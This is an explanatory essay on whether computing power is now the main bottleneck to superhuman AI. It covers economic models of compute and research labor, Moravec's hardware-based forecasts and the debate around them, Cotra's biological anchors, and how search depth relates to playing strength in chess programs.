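# Is computing power now the main bottleneck to superhuman AI?

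## What it would mean for compute to be the bottleneck

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on computing power, research ideas, the people who produce them, data, money and time. A common view in and around the AI industry is that computing power (compute) now matters most. On this view, researchers already have most of the methods that superhuman AI requires, and the main thing limiting progress is a lack of hardware to run them. People who hold this view often add that it should surprise nobody, since simple, general methods that use a great deal of computation have beaten cleverer approaches for decades.

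The view that compute is the bottleneck was easy to find in the spring of 2026. PC Gamer reported that the lead of Google AI Studio, Google's developer platform, thought people massively underappreciated the compute bottleneck. The same article quoted a user of the social network X who said that no number of ideas helps if there are too few chips to run them. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, wrote that several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, feared they had spent too little on compute. A few months earlier, the worry had been that they were spending too much. The research organization Epoch AI (2026) describes the story of what drives AI progress as "dominated by scale".

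### Three claims in one

The view combines three claims, and people often offer evidence for one of them as if it supported the others:

- The sufficiency claim: known methods would reach superhuman AI if they had enough compute.
- The scarcity claim: of all the inputs, compute is the one that limits progress most today.
- The historical claim: researchers have known for decades that brute force works.

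The strong scaling hypothesis, which the writer Gwern Branwen set out in 2020, is a pure version of the sufficiency claim. *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a series of forum essays, summarizes it as the idea that once researchers have a network design that scales, they need only train ever larger versions of it to get more sophisticated behavior. The hypothesis leaves open whether anyone has found that design yet. The essays also describe how the claim could fail. Several researchers have estimated how much computation a human brain performs, or how much evolution performed in producing one. If AI systems pass those amounts and still lack the abilities in question, the missing pieces are probably algorithmic.

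More compute could be sufficient for superhuman AI even if compute isn't the scarce input. The clearest case is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as observations arrive, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, but programs that approximate it exist, and they provably improve with more compute. In that sense, a method that would suffice with unlimited hardware has been around for years. It is of little practical use because the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for each equal step in intelligence. Doubling the world's supply of chips would barely help such a program, while a better algorithm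 might help it enormously. The claim that compute is sufficient is therefore interesting only for an amount of compute that somebody could actually build.

Compute can also be scarce even if adding more of it to known methods would not be enough to produce superhuman AI. Suppose that today's neural networks lack some ability that size alone will never give them, such as learning continually from experience. Somebody would then have to invent a new method. But researchers mostly find out whether a method works by training models with it, and a lab may well have more ideas than chips to test them on, so compute could still limit progress.

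The two claims also interact. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical world that knows exactly which designs lead to superintelligence but lacks the compute to use them efficiently. One reason it gives for why our world is different is that people have no incentive to look for algorithms they cannot run, and could not validate them if they found them. If that is right, a shortage of compute can itself keep people from discovering a method sufficient for superhuman AI.

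The historical claim could be false while the others are true. If the benefits of scale had become clear only with the neural networks of the 2010s, compute might still be both sufficient and scarce now. Even if the historical claim is true, it could settle very little, since long experience in one domain may not carry over to another. Genewein and colleagues also argue that brute force in the literal sense, simply giving a naive search program more compute, fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. They attribute the breakthroughs to more efficient search.

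### Compute and the other inputs

Strictly speaking, compute is the number of basic operations that a computer performs. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a format similar to scientific notation. People also use the word for a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Transformative AI and Compute* compares the quantity to the length of a journey, which alone does not determine how long the journey will take. A chip can also run below its rated speed, because the part that does arithmetic sits idle whenever the memory or the links between chips deliver numbers too slowly. Genewein and colleagues note that this waiting can come to dominate the running time as models grow.

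AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference compute goes into running the finished model, whether it answers a customer in a second or reasons about a proof for hours. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, mostly by training models that the company never releases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%.

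Arguments about "compute" often mix these uses of the word. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat training, inference and research compute as separate choices that a company makes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the word to mean inference compute, because the subject is AI systems that do research themselves. Tadepalli says the model does not describe how a shortage of training or experiment compute could stop progress. The distinction also matters for the news reports. The labs in Albergotti's article were worried partly because customer demand had risen faster than they foresaw, which caused a shortage of inference compute. Such a shortage slows the arrival of better models only to the extent that companies take chips away from research and training, or lose revenue that would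 have paid for them.

The remaining inputs are ideas, data, money and time. Ideas come from researchers and, increasingly, from AI systems that assist them. Data includes text from the internet and the exercises and simulated environments in which models practice. Money pays for all of this. Time matters because some steps can't be rushed. For example, Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build.

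These inputs can partly be converted into one another, so it is harder to tell which one is scarce. Compute can produce data, through simulations or through a model's own improved answers. Money can buy compute, but only if chips, power and buildings are available, and some of the labs in Albergotti's article had failed to secure them. A company may be short of compute today because it lacked money or foresight two years ago.

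### What counts as superhuman

A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, so the term "superhuman" is only useful if we specify the range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues distinguish systems that are superior in a single domain, such as AlphaGo at the board game Go and AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins, from systems that are superior in nearly all domains. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They illustrate the standard for ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, and perhaps ten times faster.

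A system at expert level in every field, but no higher in any, would already have broader expertise than any individual human. The systems of 2026 are uneven. They have produced proofs for long-open mathematical problems, but Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the systems' weaknesses.

The claim about compute concerns the broad kind of superhuman AI, but much of the historical evidence for it comes from the narrow kind. Compute could also help reach the broad kind by running more copies of a system at higher speed. More copies would not make any single copy smarter, but Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. If so, known methods would only need to reach human level for more compute to be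 enough to get the rest of the way. This assumes that so many copies could work together productively, which the same report treats as an open question.

### When an input is a bottleneck

Economists measure how much an input matters by its elasticity, the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more compute brings 0.5% more progress, the elasticity of progress with respect to compute is 0.5. An input is a bottleneck when its elasticity is high and the elasticities of the other inputs are close to zero. Being useful is not enough, because almost every input helps a little.

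Whether this happens depends on how well the inputs can replace each other. Inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of another, and complements if each is worth little without the other. Suppose a lab's researchers become four times as productive, perhaps because AI systems do much of their work, while its compute stays the same. The table shows the rate of progress under three simple formulas, where L is research labor, K is compute, and both start at 1.

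| Rate of progress | L = 1, K = 1 | L = 4, K = 1 | L = 10,000, K = 1 | L = 4, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of L and K | 1 | 2.5 | 5,000.5 | 4 |
| Square root of L × K | 1 | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| Smaller of L and K | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With the square root, progress doubles. Each input has an elasticity of one half, so compute is no more of a bottleneck than labor. With the smaller of the two, progress does not change, and even ten thousand times the labor would add nothing without more chips. In the top row, the inputs are perfect substitutes, so labor can replace compute without limit. Much of the disagreement about compute is over which row is closest to the truth. Whitfill and Wu express the choice as a single number, the elasticity of substitution, which is above one for substitutes, exactly one for the square-root case, below one for complements and zero for the bottom row. Below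 one, fixed compute puts a ceiling on progress, but Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) stresses that this ceiling may be far above the present pace.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from April 2026, works through nearly the same example with a guess at real exponents. It assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the employees of an AI company worked four times as fast, algorithms would then improve about 2.15 times as fast. But the essay attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster employees would not speed up, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The essay presents the exponents as a judgment. With a labor exponent of 0.3 or 0.7, both of which it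 describes as somewhat plausible, algorithms would improve about 1.5 or 2.6 times as fast.

Anthropic makes a similar argument in the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. It expects that doubling the number or productivity of its researchers, with everything else held constant, would fall far short of doubling the rate of progress. This is consistent with both the square root and the smaller of the two, so it doesn't establish how strongly compute limits progress.

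Elasticities also change with conditions. In the bottom row, once labor has reached 4, extra compute has an elasticity of one until compute also reaches 4, after which labor is the bottleneck. The claim that compute is the bottleneck therefore applies to a particular moment, and it needs to specify which use of compute is short and what the shortage limits.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency and measure it by how much the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. For example, according to Cunningham and colleagues, matching the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took about 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019. Effective compute is the compute a developer actually uses multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It combines better hardware,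 bigger budgets and better methods in a single number, which scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute) relate to performance.

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the computation a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use 4.5 for training compute and 3 for algorithms, which also gives more than tenfold. They add a further factor of 3 for improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, bringing the total above thirtyfold. Some authors apply the term "effective compute" to inference instead. Tadepalli uses it to measure how much research labor a given stock of chips can supply.

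Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so an error in estimating growth in one can distort the estimate for the other. Nobody directly observes algorithmic efficiency at the frontier. Researchers usually estimate how much capability has grown, divide out the growth in training compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold in a year. The estimated gain from algorithms would be twofold if training compute grew fivefold, but 2.5-fold if it grew fourfold. Companies have disclosed little about their training compute since 2024, so errors of this size are easy to make. Partly for such reasons, the estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold.

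Better measurement would not remove the problem entirely, because some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. When researchers improve the algorithms tenfold, to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 because there is too little compute to exploit the improvement. The usual calculation, which divides capability by compute, still gives 100 and so shows no algorithmic progress. If the company then doubles its compute to 200 and changes nothing else, capability rises to 40,000. The calculation now gives 200, which looks like a doubling of algorithmic efficiency even though the algorithms did not change in that period.

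## Moravec's forecast of human-level AI from hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for more than two decades, beginning no later than the mid-1970s, that hardware sets the pace of AI. He used the argument to predict when machines would match people, and that forecast is now old enough to check.

Moravec was a graduate student working on computer vision at Stanford when he wrote *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976). He wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that the computers of the time were too slow to run them. Researchers therefore looked for methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that such methods existed. He compared AI to early aviation, where even a shingle will fly with a strong enough engine, and designers can improve the wings later. More power would also let researchers compare rival ideas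 by experiment, which is close to the modern argument about compute for experiments.

Moravec calculated that the human brain was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that by 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain. But Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, recalled that a typical workstation of the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and was about as fast as a PDP-10. A million dollars therefore bought about a hundred PDP-10 equivalents instead of the million he had predicted.

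His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false". He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, though he granted that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

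McCarthy also proposed a test. If Moravec knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could run it slowly and show that it worked. Moravec estimated that a PDP-10 could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and that a newer model could do it in about nine hours. The test was fair, because an adequate method still gets the right answer on a slow computer. Moravec's essay reports no such demonstration. The belief in brute force is about fifty years old, but it was far from common knowledge in the field.

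### From the retina to the brain

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), and again in the 1998 paper, Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand what the retina does better than they understand most of the brain, and programmers had already written robot vision software that does similar work. The 1998 calculation has three steps:

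1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, about ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million MIPS. This is 10^14 operations per second.

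In 1988 Moravec had scaled up by number of neurons instead of volume and got 10^13, a tenfold difference due to the scaling rule alone.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the chess computer that had roughly equaled the world champion. Its special chips did the work of about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that a champion could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency independently.

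The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target of 100 million MIPS. But Moravec did not expect anyone to devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person when millions of real people were available. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once the hardware cost about $1,000. He extrapolated the falling price of computing and predicted that home computers would reach the target before 2030.

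### The big freeze

Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI did not improve enormously, as it should have if hardware sets the pace. Moravec's explanation is that AI researchers never got the faster machines. The power available to an individual AI program stayed near 1 MIPS for the entire period, which he called "the big freeze".

According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, AI researchers' computers gained little power between the mid-1960s and 1990 because spending per machine fell about as fast as computing got cheaper. Researchers used machines that cost about $10 million in the mid-1960s, but could afford only $1 million machines by the 1970s, $100,000 machines by the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Over the same period, computing became about a thousand times cheaper. Computer chess was the main visible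 exception, since its prestige attracted sponsors with fast computers. After 1990, machine prices had little further to fall, and the power of each machine began to double every year, reaching about 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years, programs learned to read print and recognize speech, and robots drove across the country.

The timing fits Moravec's explanation, but software also changed in the 1990s, when many new programs learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Moravec regarded this change as a result of faster hardware. At 1 MIPS, a carefully hand-written program worked best, but at 100 MIPS a program could weigh too many possibilities for a programmer to set all its parameters by hand. Text recognition did develop in this order, with hand-built feature detectors at 10 MIPS and trainable systems past 100 MIPS. Still, the timing does not show how much of the improvement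 came from hardware and how much from the new methods.

The freeze also cannot explain all of the disappointment. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1976 essay that he revised in 1978, Moravec estimated that the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as the standard AI machine. Even a laboratory that owned one would have had only one ten-thousandth of the power he thought necessary.

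### The exchange with Hanson

The journal that published the 1998 paper also published comments on it, with Moravec's replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out that the story of the freeze concerns the typical researcher's machine. If progress depends on that machine, the field could speed up greatly by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the largest machine instead, Moravec needed to show what the largest machine in AI had been between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

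Moravec answered that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer, and that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need one. A few laboratories owned Connection Machines, but these were hard to use. In 1992 he had tried to run a robot program on one with 4,096 processors and got about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop computer. He agreed that pooling hardware by confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI sites would give the remaining 1% a hundredfold increase, equal to about seven years of hardware progress, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%.

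Hanson replied that by this logic the plan was still good, since each remaining researcher would have ten times as much computing power even after the cut. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but wrote that under current circumstances "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". A few days later he offered a simple model in which a researcher and a basic computer each cost $100,000 a year, the computer starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year.

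| Researchers | Computing power for each, relative to the basic machine | Year in which the hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | about 100 | 14 |

Firing 99% of the researchers changes the date by only six years, because progress in this model comes mostly from waiting for cheaper computers. Moravec did not believe the last row, because he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in fourteen years, however good their computers. This is a substantial concession, since it means that labor can also be a bottleneck. Hanson replied that the model lacked a production function, a formula giving the rate of successful trials for each combination of researchers and MIPS. He added that if large teams had no disadvantages, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

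Hanson's other objection was to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech, handwriting and chess because these fields seemed to depend on processor speed, and had worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on the amount of knowledge in a program. If progress tracks hardware in the first group, that is little evidence that it does so in the second. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he wrote that bigger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would provide them.

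Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, called speed just one necessary condition. He recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines with very high rates of logical inference, and not much came of it. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a human's, while AI's computers had been short by a factor of a hundred million. The reply is effective against anyone who thinks hardware hardly matters, but it does not refute Duch's point that speed alone is not enough.

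### Later estimates and actual hardware

Anders Sandberg, another commentator, questioned the step from retina to brain. He noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. But a smaller ratio makes the estimate for the brain smaller, not larger. Sandberg did get a larger estimate from a separate calculation, in which he counted the signals passing between small groups of neurons in the cortex. His result was 10^16 per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting signals is misleading because what matters is the useful result of the switching. He also admitted that the retina is not typical and could bias the estimate in either direction.

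The most thorough later study is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. After comparing several methods, Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 is unlikely to be necessary. Moravec's figure is therefore on the low side but well within the range people still take seriously.

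| | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Brain: Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 |
| Brain: Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 |
| Brain: Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 |
| Brain: Sandberg, 1998 | 10^16 |
| One Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022 | 10^15 |
| A cluster of 100,000 such chips | 10^20 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the chip figures are for low-precision arithmetic, while Moravec counted general computer instructions. Even so, his hardware forecast was accurate. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for home computers that does about 10^14 operations per second, at a list price of $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 money.

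The largest supercomputers had reached the same speed twenty years earlier, in 2005, and human-level AI did not follow. If Moravec's estimate of the brain is right, the world then had a hardware overhang, meaning its computers could have run far better AI than anybody knew how to build. If his estimate is too low, there may have been no overhang, but his calculation gave the wrong target. In both cases, something besides the speed of the largest computers was limiting AI.

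### Yudkowsky's attack and the disputed date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, considers the method worthless for predicting dates. Yudkowsky (2021) makes the case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* through an invented dialogue with Moravec and later forecasters. He argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much hardware exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at that level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first and almost no information about the other two.

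Yudkowsky also compares the argument to one about energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy very differently from brains, and he thinks they use computation just as differently. The comparison goes a little too far, since many AI methods improve with more computation and none improves merely by drawing more power. It is still a good objection to forecasting AI solely from the date when computers match the brain's computing power.

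According to the essay, Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, but several readers disputed this in the comments. *Mind Children* says that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the 2010 date a misreading and took the prediction to be a broad range from 2010 to 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, looked through the book and found predictions that a personal computer would have human-equivalent computing power in forty years, which means 2028, and that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years.

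Moravec's own recollection supports the later dates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that by the mid-1980s he thought AI researchers were unlikely to get a supercomputer, and he predicted sufficient power in a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. So the 2010 date was for hardware he did not expect them to have. Yudkowsky's mistake makes the forecast look worse than it was, but Yudkowsky's main objection does not depend on the year. The forecast required knowing how much computation future methods would need, and Moravec could not have known that for 2028 either.

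### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced a much more elaborate forecast of the same type. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck. Her main change from Moravec's approach was to estimate the computing power needed to train an AI system, rather than to run one.

She started from the brain's computation and estimated how large a neural network would have to be to do comparable work. From that and the number of examples the network would need to learn from, she calculated the training compute required. Because the steps are so uncertain, she repeated the calculation with other biological quantities, or anchors, including all the computation done by animal brains during evolution, and took a weighted average. She then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate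 when somebody could afford such a training run. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the writer Scott Alexander, the result was a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky objected that Cotra had replaced one irrelevant biological quantity with another. He argued that developers look for the cheapest route to AI, and that within thirty years they would probably find one that uses computation in an entirely different way. Cotra had anticipated part of this objection. She argued in her report that the estimate is useful even if AI arrives by another route, because once the route in her model becomes affordable, somebody will probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, the forecast gives something like a latest plausible date.

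The link to biology was weak at one important point, Cotra's assumption that artificial systems were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain. Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) relays an observation by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that this number drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later, so they carried little information about the learning algorithms of 2020.

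By early 2026, a date in the 2050s looked much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) found that Cotra had been close on hardware prices and spending, and that her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but later data from Epoch AI suggest that it tripled each year. Largely for this reason, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years. When another analyst put the newer growth rates into a closely related model, the forecast for AGI was 2030.

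Cotra's forecast treated compute as the bottleneck, and it failed mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. She had said that she spent the least time on that part of the model. The corrected figure is also uncertain, because researchers infer algorithmic efficiency indirectly.

Alexander thinks Cotra's method has held up better than Yudkowsky's criticism, because progress has mostly followed measurable trends and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, disagrees and argues that inference compute was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

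Yudkowsky guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled up, would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4. But their developers also changed the training methods and let the models reason at length, so this is not a clean test of his guess.

### What the forecast left out

Moravec correctly predicted that AI with broad abilities would arrive in the 2020s. This supports his calculation less than it seems to, because several of his assumptions were wrong in ways that partly offset each other. AI needed much more computation than he assumed, but companies also supplied much more than he expected.

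The missing computation was mostly for training. GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that was well short of human level, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Alexander. A computer running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would need about thirty years to do the same training. Yudkowsky defends Moravec on this point, arguing that researchers in 1988 could not yet train networks more than a few layers deep, so nobody had much reason to expect training to take vastly more computation than running the finished system.

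By 1998, however, Moravec had seen part of the problem. He wrote that supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's computer, would learn from large training sets, and that manufacturers would copy the results into every robot. If the robot's computer runs at 10^14 operations per second, such a supercomputer would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, at least ten times what GPT-3's training required. Moravec did not say how long the training would take or include its cost in his forecast.

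Moravec also wrongly assumed that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. AI companies instead spent billions of dollars on the largest computers they could build. For training general models, the answer to Hanson's question has turned out to be the largest machine, not the typical one. In 1998 Moravec did consider that Microsoft or another company might greatly increase its researchers' computing power, but he expected this to speed up the work only "somewhat".

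Moravec also underrated specialized chips. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on the paper, suggested that reprogrammable chips might already provide enough power for human-level AI at an affordable price. Moravec replied that the advantage of such hardware may be fleeting, because he had seen many special-purpose machines become obsolete before their software was ready. One of his examples was the graphics processor, but researchers later trained most of the large neural networks on its descendants.

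## What brute-force search achieved in chess and Go

Chess is a good test of what computing power can achieve. Chess programs had fast computers decades before most of AI did, and chess ratings let us compare programs from a sixty-year span on roughly the same scale. Chess also has a brute-force method that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) explains how the method works and how Hsu's team at IBM used it to beat the world champion.

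### How a program searches a game tree

The program starts from the current position and lists every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on. The positions form a tree that branches at every ply, a single move by one player. A program that could follow every branch to the end of the game would play perfectly, but chess has far too many branches. Shannon therefore proposed stopping at a chosen depth and scoring the positions there with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is ahead, mainly by counting pieces.

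The program then works backwards using a rule called minimax. When it is the program's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position that can follow, and when it is the opponent's turn, as much as the worst, since the opponent will choose that one.

Suppose the program can play move A or move B. The opponent has two replies to A, leading to positions worth +3 and +5, so A is worth +3. The first reply to B that the program examines leads to a position worth −2, so B is worth at most −2 and the program can reject it without examining any other reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never makes the program choose a worse move than full minimax would. It saves the most work when the program examines good moves first, and none when it always examines the worst moves first.

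A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the full tree by 35. With well-ordered alpha-beta pruning, the multiplier falls to about the square root of 35, or roughly 6. A twelve-ply search then examines about 2 billion positions instead of 3 × 10^18. A Go board has 361 points, and a typical position offers about 250 moves.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Possible positions after one move by each player | 400 | about 130,000 |
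| Cost of one more ply, without pruning | × 35 | × 250 |
| Cost of one more ply, with ideal pruning | × 6 | × 16 |
| Cost of four more plies, with ideal pruning | × 1,200 | × 60,000 |
| Depth reached with 40 billion positions, with ideal pruning | 14 plies | 9 plies |

Brute-force chess programs always included some very good algorithms, and practical ones also needed quiescence search. A search that stops at a fixed depth may stop in the middle of an exchange and count a queen as won just before the opponent takes one back. Quiescence search continues past the limit, mostly along captures, until the position is quiet. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search examines two to four times as many positions, whereas four more plies can require up to a thousand times as many, so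 quiescence search could be worth as much as a speedup of several hundred times.

### Playing strength and search depth

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs was the first to measure carefully how much a chess computer improves by searching deeper. His machine Belle, which had special chess hardware, was the strongest chess computer in the world in the early 1980s. Thompson had Belle play copies of itself that differed only in how many plies they searched.

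The results are in Elo points, a rating scale on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that Belle gained an average of 246 points per ply in Thompson's first experiment, which covered depths of three to eight plies, and 217 in a second that went to nine plies. Other teams later got between 195 and 232 points per ply with their own programs.

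It was less clear whether the gains shrank with depth. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that Belle's improvement slowed above about 2,000 Elo points and seven plies. But Thompson's matches had only 20 games each, and Heinz calculated that a reliable answer would take at least 1,000 games per match. Heinz then played 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, one of the best commercial programs of the time.

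| Depths compared (plies) | Score of the deeper version | Share of games drawn | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 71.5% | 30.5% | 159 |
| 7 and 6 | 72.5% | 35.5% | 169 |
| 8 and 7 | 68.8% | 40.4% | 137 |
| 9 and 8 | 66.4% | 45.3% | 118 |
| 10 and 9 | 65.6% | 48.5% | 112 |
| 11 and 10 | 64.1% | 51.3% | 101 |
| 12 and 11 | 61.9% | 52.4% | 84 |

The gain from searching one ply deeper fell by half between seven plies and twelve, as the deeper version drew more games but did not lose more. This was probably because both versions made fewer mistakes for the other to exploit. If so, the decline is partly due to chess itself, where good play by both sides tends to end in a draw. Extra search might keep helping at greater depths in a game without that tendency.

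Even if every extra ply added the same number of points, a program would have to multiply its computation each time to keep improving at that rate. If each extra ply multiplies the computation by six and adds 200 points, then doubling the computation adds about 77 points, however much the program already uses.

### Deep Blue

One of Hsu's original goals was to find out what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, had 30 processors and 480 chess chips designed by Hsu. It examined about 200 million positions per second, or close to 40 billion in the three minutes it had for a move. It usually searched about 12 plies ahead, and up to about 40 along forcing lines, in which threats leave a player few sensible replies.

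Hsu estimates that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chess chip did for one position. On that basis, Deep Blue did the work of a computer running 8 trillion instructions per second. Much of that work was applying chess knowledge. The chip had circuits for features of a position that chess books discuss. The team added circuits for other features because computers misplay positions that no human would.

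The team that designed Deep Blue's 1997 chip gave chess knowledge priority over speed. Hsu attributes this choice to two earlier matches. In 1984 the program Cray Blitz, running on a supercomputer, lost 4–0 to David Levy, a human master of about equal strength who knew how to exploit its weaknesses. In 1996 an earlier Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but he had found its weak points and won the last two. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu writes. The team made the weight of each feature adjustable so that they could correct weaknesses during a match, and they changed the weights between games in 1997.

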